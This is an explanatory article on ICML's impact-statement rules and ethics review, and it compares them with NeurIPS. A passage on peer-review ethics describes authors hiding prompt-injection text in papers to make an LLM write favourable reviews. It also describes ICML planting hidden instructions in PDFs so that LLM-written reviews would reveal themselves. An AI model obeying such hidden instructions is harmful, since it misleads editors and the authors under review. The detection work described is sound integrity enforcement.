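# Impact statements and ethics review at ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning

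## What must ICML authors write about the impact of their work, and since when?

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is an annual conference where researchers present new work in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which computer systems learn from data. It covers the whole field, related subjects such as statistics, and applications such as robotics and computational biology. The other two leading machine learning conferences are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), which also covers computational neuroscience, and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which invites papers from every area of machine learning.

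Since its 2024 conference, ICML has required most authors to include an impact statement, a section on the ethical aspects of their work and its future consequences for society. That year it also set up a committee of ethics reviewers, who comment on papers that raise ethical concerns.

The impact statement is reviewed with the rest of the paper. A submission is a single PDF with a main body of at most eight pages, and reviewers and authors do not learn each other's names. ICML aims for three reviews of each paper. According to ICML, a reviewer needs roughly the research experience of a second-year graduate student and at least two published papers as a primary author, and reads five or six submissions. Authors then answer the reviews, but they cannot upload a revised paper during the discussion. An area chair, who is at least a junior professor or holds a similar rank in industry, oversees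 the reviews of a group of papers and recommends which to accept. The program chairs, who rank above the area chairs and organise one year's conference, set the submission rules and make the final decisions. In 2026 the process took three months, from the submission deadline on 28 January to the decisions on 30 April. After acceptance, authors upload a "camera-ready" version, the final text for the proceedings, in which they can still make changes.

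### From general guidelines to a required section

Before ICML had any such rule, the NeurIPS program chairs asked authors for a section on broader impact in 2020 (NeurIPS, 2021). A blog post from December 2020 reported hearing that ICML would do the same, but ICML did not do so for 2021. The call for papers it circulated that year, with a deadline of 4 February 2021, does not ask for an impact statement and has no section on ethics. It uses the word "impact" only once, listing "potential for scientific and technological impact" among the grounds for judging results. The ICML author instructions for that year cover length, anonymity and code. The closest thing to an ethical requirement is a box to confirm that the submission follows the code of conduct.

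In 2022, ICML took a first step by requiring authors, in its *Publication Ethics*, to follow the NeurIPS ethics guidelines. Authors had to make a "reasonable effort" to find risks in their methods, application or data. If there were any, they were to explain their decisions and possible mitigations. ICML did not specify where in the paper this discussion should go, and did not mention it in the 2022 call for papers, whose short ethics paragraph concerns plagiarism and the misuse of confidential information.

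Reviewers had to answer yes or no on ICML's *Review Form* to whether they had concerns about the ethics of the research. If they answered yes, the paper went to an "ethics board". In the call, the organisers gave a board of the same name the job of investigating misconduct, so it may not have been a specialised research ethics committee like the one ICML has now.

For 2023 the ICML organisers wrote paper guidelines based on the NeurIPS paper checklist, a list of questions introduced in 2021. One question was whether authors had discussed potential negative effects on society, such as disinformation and problems with privacy or fairness. ICML advised authors to consider any direct path from their work to a harmful application, people who might lose while others gained, and harm from intended use as well as from misuse. Other questions covered the consent of people whose data the authors used,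 the pay of crowd workers and the terms of websites from which authors had collected data.

Authors were to check their own papers against this list, and reviewers were to take it into account. Neither the guidelines nor ICML's 2023 call asked authors to submit their answers or write a separate statement. An author who saw nothing to discuss could leave the subject out, and readers could not then tell whether the author had thought about it.

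The required statement closed that gap. Kolter, Heller and colleagues (2023), the program chairs of the coming conference, announced it late that year in *ICML 2024*, together with the ethics review committee. Their one stated reason was to bring ICML "more in line with the practice at ICLR and NeurIPS". They did not argue in the announcement that impact statements had improved research elsewhere, or explain what a reader should gain from one, though they promised a later post on the review process. They also offered a ready-made response for authors who saw no ethical implications beyond those of machine learning in general.

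ICML chose the older of the two forms that NeurIPS had tried, a written statement. A forum post from 2020, *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, quotes the NeurIPS rule of that year, and the first sentence of ICML's 2024 rule repeats it almost word for word. ICML left out the instruction that followed in the NeurIPS text, to discuss both positive and negative outcomes. ICML also reissued the checklist-like guidelines for 2024 with the same questions, so authors that year had both a list to think through and a section to write.

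### The rule as it stands

The latest version of the rule is in the 2026 call for papers. The 2027 call had not been published by 30 November 2026, although full papers for that conference are due on 22 January 2027. According to the ICML website on that November date, the call would appear "soon".

For 2026, ICML required a statement of the potential broader impact of the work, "including its ethical aspects and future societal consequences". Authors put it in a separate section at the end of the paper, beside the acknowledgements and before the references. The statement does not count towards the page limit and has no minimum length.

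Authors can keep the section very short. Where the ethical and social implications are the well-established ones of advancing machine learning, ICML asks for no substantial discussion and lets authors copy a template sentence, which in fact consists of two sentences. The first runs: "This paper presents work whose goal is to advance the field of machine learning." In the second, authors state that there are "many potential societal consequences of our work", and then add: "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here." Authors who use this wording do not deny that their work has consequences. They only record their judgement that none of them needs a mention. (In 2024 and 2025 the template read "none which we feel", so anyone who counts its uses by text search has to look for both versions.)

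Authors might paste in the template without thinking, and the organisers seem to have anticipated this. They encourage authors to consider whether anything deserves more discussion, "as this statement will be apparent if the paper is later flagged". A reviewer or area chair flags a paper to ask for an ethics review. If someone flags a face recognition paper with the template statement, for example, the ethics reviewers will see that its authors found nothing worth highlighting, though ICML doesn't penalise that in itself.

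On 6 February 2025, a week after that year's deadline, ICML confirmed that the impact statement was compulsory but said it would not desk-reject papers without one (reject them before review). Reviewers could take the absence into account. By comparison, the 2026 author instructions say that papers with a main body of more than eight pages will be rejected automatically. The 2026 FAQ has no entry on missing statements, so it is unclear whether ICML was as lenient that year.

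Between 2024 and 2026 the core of the rule hardly changed, but the organisers added to the text around it. In 2024 ICML ended the passage with the warning about flagged papers, without explaining in the call what a flag was. In 2025 ICML added that reviewers and area chairs may flag a submission and that an ethics committee then comments on it. It also said that the committee cannot reject papers but the program chairs can "in extreme cases", regardless of scientific merit. Most of this was already available outside the call in 2024, when ICML told reviewers how to flag a paper and who would decide if an ethical problem had no remedy.

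Position papers, which argue for a view about what the field should do rather than report results, no longer need an impact statement. ICML opened a separate track for them in 2024, and that year's main call has no exception for them. The organisers made the statement optional on this track in 2025 and dropped the requirement for 2026, explaining that "the position paper itself should explain the impact". This makes good sense for a paper on regulation or copyright. It fits less well with a paper that argues for one line of technical research over another, whose authors might never ask who could be harmed. Reviewers on the track do at least judge whether a position is important, and ICML lists risks and benefits among the things they should weigh.

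The call for papers, which contains the rule on impact statements, offered no advice on writing them until 8 May 2025, when the organisers added a link to a post of tips written for NeurIPS 2020. That was more than three months after the paper deadline, so authors submitting in January 2026 were the first to have the link in time. The 2023 and 2024 guidelines had already pointed to some unofficial NeurIPS advice.

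In 2026, ICML also began publishing the originally submitted version of every accepted paper alongside the camera-ready version and the reviews. The change does not mention impact statements, but it lets anyone compare what authors wrote about impact before and after review.

### Which risks authors have to discuss

The call does not specify which consequences authors should discuss. Most of the guidance is in ICML's *Research Ethics*, a page of standards for the 2026 conference. Authors must make a reasonable effort to identify risks "directly associated" with their methods, their application, or the way they collect and use data. They should discuss these risks thoughtfully and give reasons for their decisions. ICML strongly encourages them to propose ways of reducing the risks where feasible, but does not require this.

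The page sorts ethical problems into categories, most of them with an example of what authors should do:

- On discrimination, authors of a hiring algorithm should acknowledge the risk of bias and ideally analyse it.
- On harmful applications, authors of work with a direct connection to human rights, such as weapons research, should discuss the dangers of the application.
- On research practice, authors who study human subjects should show that they followed their institution's procedure for ethical approval or were exempt from it.
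- On privacy, authors whose data could identify people should make reasonable efforts to keep those people unrecognisable in what they publish.
- On the law, authors should give evidence, where appropriate, that they followed local rules, and they are responsible for complying with the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, where it applies.

The final category, research integrity, covers plagiarism, fraud and similar misconduct. These flags go straight to the program chairs and have little to do with the impact statement.

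ICML does not require authors to deal "comprehensively" with risks that may fall outside the reasonable scope of the research, especially those that arise when somebody applies a general-purpose method in an unforeseeable or speculative way. The word "comprehensively" leaves some doubt about whether authors may omit such risks or should still mention them briefly.

The first year's rules did not include this exemption. In its *Publication Ethics* for 2024, ICML expected authors to explain their reasoning and potential mitigations "whenever there are risks" associated with the work, and weapons researchers had to include recommendations for reducing those risks. The 2025 version narrowed the duty to risks directly associated with the work, excused speculative ones, and told weapons researchers that they "may" suggest mitigations. ICML thus asks for less foresight than it did at first. Its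 legal demands have increased, however, since the 2025 version also introduced a list of practices that the EU AI Act bans, such as inferring people's emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons.

Reviewers also grade this discussion. ICML's 2026 review form includes a question on whether authors have adequately discussed the limitations and potential negative social impact of their work, with advice to reward candour about them. The form also lists "unaddressed ethical considerations" among the possible grounds for the lowest score, and a paper should have none to earn either of the two highest scores.

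The template is enough, for example, for a paper proving that a variant of gradient descent, the standard method of training a model through many small corrections, converges. Convergence means that, under stated assumptions, the corrections bring the model ever closer to a solution. The paper uses no personal data and proposes no application. A government could train a surveillance system with the method, but a weather service could use it just as well. ICML tells area chairs that they can dismiss a flag on a purely theoretical paper when the contribution "could equally apply to many other applications". If the paper also tested the method on hospital records, it would have a privacy risk directly tied to its data, and the template alone would be a poor choice.

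ICML says that authors who use datasets with copyrighted material, for example to train an image generator on pictures from the web, should "acknowledge and address this in the impact statement". The organisers call it "controversial" whether such training counts as fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission, and they do not take a side. Authors may choose where in the paper to discuss the other risks on the page, but they should discuss this one in the impact statement, so the template text alone is not enough.

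ICML does not specify what authors must do to "address" the matter. In a reasonable statement for the image generator, the authors might name the dataset, acknowledge that it contains copyrighted works, explain on what basis they used them, and report any steps they took to stop the model from reproducing individual pictures. Much of the text on the web is also copyrighted, so the rule, read literally, requires a similar passage from anyone who trains a language model on web pages. It is less clear whether the rule covers authors who only adapt a model that somebody else trained, since they may never have handled the original data.

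## What happens when an ICML paper is flagged, and does the research change?

Reviewers and area chairs can both flag an ICML paper for ethics review. On the 2026 review form, ICML asks reviewers who see an ethical problem to flag the paper, tick the kinds of expertise an ethics reviewer would need, and explain their concerns in detail.

ICML instructs area chairs to sort the flags before any paper goes to the ethics committee, and many flags can end at that point. ICML already had this step in 2024, the committee's first year. The call for papers, however, says that every flagged paper goes to the committee.

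### What a reviewer can flag

The form has a box for "Other" and the six areas already listed from ICML's research ethics standards. To see how they work in practice, imagine a paper on software that infers from classroom video when pupils are frustrated. A reviewer might ask:

- Discrimination, bias and fairness: does the software misread pupils from some ethnic groups more often than others?
- Inappropriate applications and impact: could a school use it to punish children for how they feel?
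- Responsible research practice: did the pupils and their parents consent, and did the university's ethics board approve the study?
- Privacy and security: do recognisable faces appear in the paper or the published dataset?
- Legal compliance: was it lawful to build this?
- Research integrity: did the authors copy the method from somebody else?

The entry on legal compliance is by far the longest, because ICML lists eight kinds of AI system that the EU AI Act bans, with 2 February 2025 as the starting date. They are systems that:

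- manipulate people's decisions subliminally or deceptively, with significant harm as the actual or likely result;
- exploit age, disability or social and economic status to influence behaviour, again with significant harm;
- rate people by their social behaviour or personality, so that they suffer unfavourable treatment;
- predict from personality traits whether someone will commit a crime;
- build face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or security cameras;
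- infer emotions in workplaces or education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- sort people by their biometric data to work out sensitive facts about them, such as their race, religion, politics, union membership or sexuality;
- collect biometric information in public places in real time for law enforcement, with very limited exceptions.

The classroom software looks like emotion inference in education. The first question would be whether the Act applies to these authors and this project, so rejection isn't automatic.

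### Who decides what to do with a flag

ICML area chairs have to classify every paper they handle, even those nobody flagged, by choosing one of four options. This gives them a chance to catch something the reviewers missed.

Area chairs can choose "no action necessary" if they see no problem, or if the concern is too slight or only loosely connected to the paper. They choose "AC involvement" if the reviewers and authors are already dealing with the issue, or if they think they can handle it themselves. ICML expects authors to settle many cases this way, by adding a fuller discussion of the risks or of the steps they took to obey local law. Area chairs ask for an ethics review when they can't handle the issue or are unsure whether there is one. Suspected plagiarism and similar misconduct go to the program chairs.

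This gives the area chair a lot of discretion. ICML's instructions contain no separate check on flags that an area chair dismisses.

If the classroom paper does need an ethics review, the area chair selects the main area of concern so that the paper goes to ethics reviewers with the right expertise. Two of them write reviews. In 2026, the ordinary reviews were due on 12 March, and the discussion with authors ran from 24 March to 7 April. ICML tries to deliver the ethics reviews during that discussion and forwards each one as it comes in.

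Ethics reviewers should suggest a remedy where they can, and the area chair must then make sure the authors carry it out. It's not obvious how the area chair can do this. Authors cannot upload a revised paper during the discussion, so the area chair can get little more than a promise at that stage. The change would first appear in the camera-ready version, and ICML's instructions don't describe any check of that version against the ethics reviews.

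If the researchers had consent for the classroom videos and forgot to mention it, they can fix the paper by adding a paragraph. But revision can't fix some problems, such as filming children without consent. When the ethics reviewers find a problem like this, one of the ethics chairs, who lead the committee, acts as a third reviewer and recommends what to do. The program chairs then decide, with input from the ethics chair and the area chair.

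Reviewers can also give a paper a low overall score on ethical grounds, so it can be rejected without reaching the committee. Such a rejection would look like any other.

### Why misconduct takes a different route

ICML separates research ethics from peer-review ethics. Research ethics covers how people do their research and its possible effects. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* sets the rules for how authors and reviewers behave during reviewing. The ethics committee doesn't handle breaches of those rules or complaints about research integrity, even though reviewers use the same flag to raise integrity complaints.

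ICML gives no reason for the bypass, but it may be that ethics review and misconduct investigations are different kinds of work. An ethics reviewer comments on research and proposes improvements, while someone who investigates plagiarism, or a ring of researchers who arrange good reviews for each other, has to establish who did what and perhaps punish those responsible. ICML gives that job to the program chairs, an integrity chair and an oversight committee. They can impose sanctions, and may share offenders' names with other conferences and journals that ask.

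The penalties can also reach beyond one paper. ICML can reject all of an author's submissions if one contains a prompt injection, which is hidden text meant to manipulate a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots), perhaps into writing a favourable review. It can do so even if that author did not know about the hidden text. In *What’s New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, the program chairs, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, warned the heads of research groups about this risk. The organisers were more lenient in 2025, when they found hidden prompts in a handful of accepted papers about a week before the conference. They reported the authors to ICML's oversight committee and board but let the papers stand.

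The best-known rejections of 2026 also concerned peer-review ethics. In March, ICML desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because some of their authors had broken the rules on using language models when reviewing other papers. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers detected this. Most submissions must name an author who will review other papers in return. ICML let some reviewers use language models for limited purposes and banned them for others, who had agreed to the ban. The organisers then hid instructions in the submitted PDFs for any language model to include two phrases in its review, drawn at random from a list of 170,000.

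The phrases turned up in 795 reviews by 506 people who had accepted the ban, and someone checked each case by hand. Of these reviewers, 398 were the named reviewers for the 497 papers, which were still under consideration. Nobody had found anything unethical in the research itself. Counting these papers as ethics-review decisions would give a very misleading picture of how strict ICML's ethics committee is.

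### How much work 56 ethics reviewers can do

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML 2026 had 24,661 submissions, 17,886 reviewers, 1,728 area chairs and 56 ethics reviewers, or one ethics reviewer for about every 440 submissions.

ICML does not appear to have published, for any year, how many papers reviewers flagged, how many went to the committee, or how many the program chairs rejected on ethical grounds. Any estimate of the workload therefore has to use a rate from another conference. NeurIPS (2023) reported flags on 3.77% of its submissions that year. As an illustration, the same rate at ICML 2026 would mean about 930 flagged papers. Each ethics reviewer would have to write about 17 reviews if each paper received one, or about 33 if each received the two that ICML tells area chairs to expect. Ordinary reviewers read five or six submissions.

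Area chairs would reduce this load by sorting the flagged papers, but to bring it down to five or six papers per ethics reviewer, they would have to send on only about one flagged paper in six. The committee could perhaps take more, since an ethics review deals with a narrower question than a full review. At this rate there would be roughly one flagged paper for every two area chairs, so the area chairs, who make most of the decisions, would get little practice at them.

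Counts of ethics reviews and their outcomes would settle much of this. In *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research*, a report for the Computing Research Association, Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues (2024) recommended that conferences set up separate ethics committees and disclose how many ethics reviews they carry out, with broad categories of outcome. They thought organisers could do this while keeping the details of each case confidential. ICML already had an ethics committee by then, but its review counts are still missing.

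Individual cases are also hard to find. For accepted papers, ICML publishes the anonymised reviews, the area chairs' summaries and the discussion with authors. It does not list ethics reviews among these, and no ICML ethics review appears to be public. When a paper is rejected, its authors choose whether to publish the reviews, so the public would probably not see a paper that the program chairs rejected on ethical grounds.

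### What authors change after a flag

The best evidence on whether flags change research comes from ICLR, which publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte et al., 2026) used these records to see what happened to flagged papers after ICLR first rejected them. ICLR's reviewers have no influence over the authors after a rejection, so if the authors still fix the problem before publishing elsewhere, that would be a sign that they took the concern seriously.

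The researchers collected 47,893 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 with an ethics flag. The 2021 data contain no public flags, but the yearly count rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn. The researchers searched a database of scholarly work for later versions of these papers, allowing for changes of title and co-authors. They then read the 601 best matches and kept the 446 that were clearly the same project.

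For each of these pairs, they found the original concern, compared the relevant parts of the two versions, and put the result into one of five categories. "Procedures" here means things like consent, oversight and data access, while "methods" means the data, models, evaluations and experimental design.

| What changed in relation to the flag | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing observable | 217 | 48.7% |
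| Mainly the wording (claims, limitations, discussion of harms) | 153 | 34.3% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Primarily procedures | 14 | 3.1% |
| Primarily methods | 5 | 1.1% |

In 370 of the 446 cases (83%), the authors did not change the methods or procedures that had raised the concern. In the other 76, they made changes such as removing identifying details, introducing consent or review by an ethics board, adding safety evaluations, or releasing their data differently.

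Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers, picked to cover different outcomes. Authors often replied to the ethical criticism at length, and some made partial concessions that disappeared from the next version. In most of these cases, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical issue.

The researchers invited 25 authors to an interview, and three agreed. One described the resubmitted work as "mostly similar", with an extra table and more metrics, and thought that reviews served mostly to filter out papers. Another thought several criticisms were fair but saw the main one as a matter of presentation. That author's team cut the disputed part, rewrote the introduction for computer scientists and recruited 5,000 people for another round of data labelling. The third compared reviewing to a "coin flip", and rewrote the introduction and abstract but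 left the methods and results essentially unchanged.

The interviews are interesting but offer little evidence about ethics flags, since much of what the three authors said is about peer review in general. Adding 5,000 participants is a lot of work to fix a problem of presentation, so the line between rewriting a paper and changing the research may be less clear than the five categories make it look.

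The 83% figure also needs care because the data come only from ICLR and cover only papers that ICLR rejected or authors withdrew. Nishi and colleagues expect the same mechanisms at ICML, which has a similar cycle of review, reply and decision, but they acknowledge that the numbers may differ. A conference has the most leverage over a paper it is about to accept, and the study has no evidence on whether authors keep their promises in that situation.

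This method also misses projects that authors abandoned, and leading someone to drop a harmful project would be the strongest effect a flag could have. On the other hand, there is no comparison group of unflagged papers. Researchers often add experiments or change their data after a rejection, so some of the 76 papers might have changed in the same way without a flag. The true effect could therefore be larger or smaller than 17%.

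ICML expects many authors to resolve a flag by discussing the risks more fully, which Nishi and colleagues would class as mainly a change of wording. So some of the 153 papers in that group may have done what ICML wanted. The 217 papers with no related change are more worrying, although the researchers did not separate justified flags from mistaken ones.

### Earlier review, disclosure and the threat of rejection

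Nishi and colleagues propose that authors who resubmit a paper should confidentially disclose any earlier ethics flag, its category, and whether they changed the research or dispute the concern. An independent ethics reviewer could then consider the issue without being bound by the earlier verdict. This seems sensible, because if only one reviewer noticed a concern, the next group may easily miss it. But it would rely on authors' honesty, since ICML could check the disclosures fairly easily for papers previously submitted to ICLR, where flags are public, but could hardly check most others.

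Their other main proposal is an ethics review before the full paper, while authors can still change how they collect data or run experiments. This would address the deeper problem, because by the time anyone flags the classroom paper, the filming is over. But if every ICML submission in 2026 had needed an early review, each of the 56 ethics reviewers would have had to read 440 proposals.

Computer security researchers have run into the same difficulty. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, interviewed 20 people in the field, half of them senior researchers, about ethics rules at its four leading conferences. At three of the four, much as at ICML, reviewers flag papers, an ethics committee advises, and the program chairs decide. Three junior interviewees wanted to consult such a committee earlier, but at least four senior ones thought there were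 too few people to provide that advice. Two senior interviewees recalled a service where authors could ask about ethics in advance. It closed because hardly anyone was interested, and the authors who most needed advice may not have been thinking about ethics beforehand.

The interviewees broadly agreed that a conference must be able to reject unethical work. Without that threat, a former program chair said, people inclined to act unethically would have no incentive to behave better. Most saw rejection as a last resort, to be used only after the authors have had a chance to respond. Much as ICML does, they distinguished problems that authors can still fix, such as failing to warn a company about a security hole, from harm to participants that has already happened.

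Two interviewees dismissed the concern that authors can simply publish elsewhere, saying that papers at lesser venues have little impact and do little for a career. But a third had seen one of the four conferences accept a paper that another had rejected on ethical grounds. Nishi and colleagues want to use disclosure to prevent this.

Some security conferences have instead accepted a controversial paper and printed a statement about its ethics on the first page. Opinions on this were mixed. The statement makes the decision transparent and warns others against similar work, but accepting the paper also sets a precedent, and the copies that authors post online often lack the statement.

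Hantke and colleagues interviewed 20 volunteers, who valued the committees as a second set of eyes, though junior researchers knew little about how the committees worked. The volunteers were probably more interested in ethics than most, and the interviewers had told them to ignore feasibility. Their opinions are more useful for spotting the committees' weaknesses than for judging whether the committees reduce harm.

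They noticed that a committee sees only what others send it, and that reviewers with a technical focus may overlook an ethical problem. This weakness applies to ICML too. Its area chairs provide a second look, but they are also machine learning researchers. One interviewee suggested that the committee should also check papers at random. Checking a random 1% of ICML's 2026 submissions would have meant reviewing about 247 papers, or roughly nine extra reviews for each ethics reviewer.

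## How do ICML's rules differ from those of NeurIPS?

The idea behind impact statements is older than the rules of either conference. *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021), a proposal first circulated in 2018, argued that computing researchers advertised the benefits of their work and ignored the harm. It compared this to a medical profession that writes about the benefits of a treatment but not its side effects.

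They wanted reviewers to make authors "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative", and back up what they wrote with references. As a first test of what was reasonable, they suggested that authors should address any harm relevant to their paper that the media had reported widely. For example, someone who invents a device that lets disabled people do a task without a paid helper would have to discuss the helper's lost job and the user's loss of companionship.

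Hecht and colleagues thought reviewers should not reject a paper for its harms, even if its own authors expected it to do more harm than good. They thought researchers who kept choosing such projects should instead find it hard to get jobs and promotions, as plagiarists do.

They expected authors to object that nobody can foresee every use of a technology, and answered that authors already make predictions whenever they promise benefits. That answer works well for a paper whose authors promise to improve healthcare, but less well for one on a general method whose authors promise no particular benefit. They also expected some authors to write boilerplate, which they discouraged but still considered an improvement, since papers at the time almost never mentioned harm.

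### The NeurIPS requirement of 2020

NeurIPS adopted much of this two years later. Its *Call For Papers* (2020) required a statement of broader impact "to provide a balanced perspective", and told authors to cover good and bad outcomes. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) quotes a longer explanation from the organisers, who wanted researchers to think about "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as beneficial applications. Deborah Raji, a researcher who later helped run the NeurIPS ethics review, suggested to VentureBeat (2020) that the requirement was also a response to ethically questionable work that conferences had published in the previous year, including an algorithm for generating comments that could spread misinformation on social media.

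Roger Grosse, a machine learning researcher in Toronto, complained that the NeurIPS rule would trivialise important issues. Prunkl and colleagues saw the same risk, since authors might believe they could foresee the consequences of their research in a short section. They also compared the rule with institutional review boards, which approve studies on human subjects before the research starts. The NeurIPS statement covered far more kinds of research and more distant effects, but authors wrote it after finishing the work.

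Like ICML now, NeurIPS (2020) let some authors avoid discussing societal impacts. Its FAQ said that those with very theoretical or general work could write that the section did not apply, or state, "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence." ICML's template sentence claims less, because it doesn't deny that there are consequences. That makes it easier to use honestly, but readers learn less from it because almost any author could use it.

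### Could NeurIPS reject a paper over its statement?

The 2020 NeurIPS rules look contradictory. In the call for papers, the organisers reserved the right to reject a submission on ethical grounds "regardless of scientific quality or contribution", for instance if it reinforced unfair bias or had harm as its primary purpose. But they also told authors that they would not reject a paper solely because of its broader impact section, and Prunkl and colleagues repeat this.

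Both are correct, because the call was about the research and the answer to authors was about the text. The review form in NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) had a separate question for each. Reviewers first judged whether the authors had adequately addressed the broader impact of their work, then indicated whether the submission raised ethical concerns. NeurIPS told them to rate the paper independently of their answer to the second question.

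In practice, NeurIPS did reject papers on ethical grounds. *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, quotes the organisers' account. They sent ethics reviewers 13 papers that had strong technical reviews and an ethics flag. They rejected four because of ethical considerations and accepted seven on conditions. Some of the seven needed a thorough revision of the broader impact section, and others needed changes such as the removal of a problematic dataset. So a poor statement could not get a paper rejected by itself, but it could delay the acceptance of a flagged paper.

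It is harder to say whether the four rejections were fair. The blogger could not tell from the organisers' account what criteria they had used, and warned that enforcing professional ethics can be hard to distinguish from rejecting papers because of their research questions.

### The checklist and the wider ethics review

NeurIPS dropped the required section after one year and introduced its paper checklist. NeurIPS (2021) explained that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it. The wish for guidance fits an earlier experiment that Prunkl and colleagues describe, in which nanoscience researchers had to list the risks of their projects when applying for grants. Most wrote about minor risks such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future effects on society. In interviews, the researchers said they had lacked guidance on how to assess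 impacts.

NeurIPS's *Checklist* (2021) asked, "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors no longer had to list positive impacts, which Hecht and colleagues argued they already promoted. The impact section had become optional, but NeurIPS still wanted authors to discuss negative impacts. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) says submissions are "expected to include" this discussion, along with ways to reduce any risks the authors identify.

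Ethics review grew in the same year. According to *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021), reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, about 2.9%. The organisers recruited 105 ethics reviewers and assigned two to each flagged paper, including papers with little chance of acceptance. They conditionally accepted eight papers, all of which eventually got in. They rejected another paper on ethical grounds because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the camera-ready deadline. One more was rejected from a separate track for datasets, partly for ethical reasons.

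This widened ethics review without making it harsher, since the much smaller trial in 2020 had ended in four rejections. Bengio and colleagues described the review's purpose as "educational, not prohibitive".

They also found that flags depended heavily on who reviewed a paper. That year NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two independent committees to see how consistent reviewing was. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but both flagged only three of the same papers. The ethics reviewers often disagreed too. Among papers with two ethics reviews, both reviewers saw no ethical issue in about 35%, and only one reviewer saw an issue in another 26%.

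The reviewers had missed some problems. Late in the process, the program chairs searched the submissions for keywords and found papers on generating faces or voices, and others that used datasets whose creators had withdrawn them for ethical reasons. Bengio and colleagues recommended that such searches become routine, and the ethics chairs ran another in 2022.

In 2022, careless flags were the more obvious problem at NeurIPS. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that 115 of the 419 flagged main-track papers had no category of concern. Someone had to check all 115 by hand, and 103 had no apparent ethical issue. The form gave reviewers no space to explain their flags. ICML avoids this by asking reviewers to describe the concern in detail.

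The problems were more serious in the datasets track, where 31 of 81 flagged papers had confirmed ethical issues. The ethics chairs considered four severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance.

### What the flag counts show

NeurIPS had released a provisional Code of Ethics in 2022 and made it formal in 2023. The ethics chairs then published flag counts for both years:

| | 2022 | 2023 |
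|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 10,858 | 13,321 |
| Flagged papers | 474 | 502 |
| Flag rate, all papers | 4.37% | 3.77% |
| Flag rate, main track | 3.48% | 3.20% |
| Flag rate, datasets track | 25.06% | 10.96% |

The 2022 figures are a little uncertain, because the counts that Luccioni and colleagues gave for the two tracks add up to 500.

The NeurIPS chairs took the lower rate as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. That may be true of people who build datasets, but the main-track rate hardly moved. Another possible explanation is that main-track reviewers in 2023 had to name at least one area of concern, which may have deterred those who would previously have ticked the box without a reason. This requirement probably also accounts for part of the rise in flags for discrimination and bias, from 47 papers to 122. The flag rate also depends on what reviewers notice, and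 the 2021 experiment suggests that different reviewers notice rather different things.

### What NeurIPS asks for in 2026

In its main-track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) requires a checklist but not a section called "broader impacts". Authors should still consider potential negative effects and can discuss them anywhere in the paper, within the page limit. NeurIPS (2025) had the same rule.

Authors answer each question on the NeurIPS checklist with yes, no or N/A (not applicable) and briefly justify the answer. According to a copy of the guidelines headed *paper information checklist*, NeurIPS desk-rejects papers that lack the checklist. But it tells reviewers that a "no" is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and that they should reward authors for being open about negative impacts.

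Of the two imaginary papers from earlier, the one proving that a variant of gradient descent converges could answer N/A and explain that its theorem has no particular application. The classroom software paper could answer yes and point to its paragraph on misread pupils and punitive schools. Without that paragraph, it would have to answer no and explain why.

Besides the checklist, NeurIPS has a Code of Ethics that requires authors to pay crowd workers at least the local minimum wage, and to stop using datasets that their creators have withdrawn, except to audit or criticise them. NeurIPS also refuses research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems", whereas ICML asks weapons researchers to discuss the dangers.

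### Where the two conferences differ now

ICML brought back the required impact statement in 2024, three years after NeurIPS had dropped its own, even though the ICML organisers wanted to move closer to NeurIPS. They did move closer in other respects. ICML adapted its ethics guidelines from the NeurIPS code, and its six named areas of concern also appear on the 2021 NeurIPS form, which had a seventh about inadequate evaluation of data and algorithms.

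| | NeurIPS 2020 | NeurIPS 2026 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What authors provide | Separate section | Checklist answer, with any discussion placed anywhere in the paper | Separate section |
| Counts towards page limit? | No | The discussion does, the checklist doesn't | No |
| If authors see nothing to discuss | "Not applicable" or a ready-made sentence | N/A with a justification | Template sentence |
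| Which papers get an ethics review | Flagged papers with strong technical reviews | Flagged papers | Flagged papers that the area chair sends on |
| Can the conference reject on ethical grounds? | Yes | Yes, the program chairs can in extreme cases | Yes, the program chairs can in extreme cases |

ICML's separate section has practical advantages for both reviewers and authors. Bengio and colleagues found that the pointers in the NeurIPS checklist did not give ethics reviewers enough information, so many had to read the whole paper in a short time. They thought designated sections on negative impact and limitations would make the job easier, though a full reading might still be necessary. ICML authors can also write about harm without losing space for their results.

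NeurIPS authors who answer N/A must write their own reason, while ICML supplies the wording. Hecht and colleagues defended boilerplate, arguing that it would at least mention negative impacts, but ICML's template mentions none.

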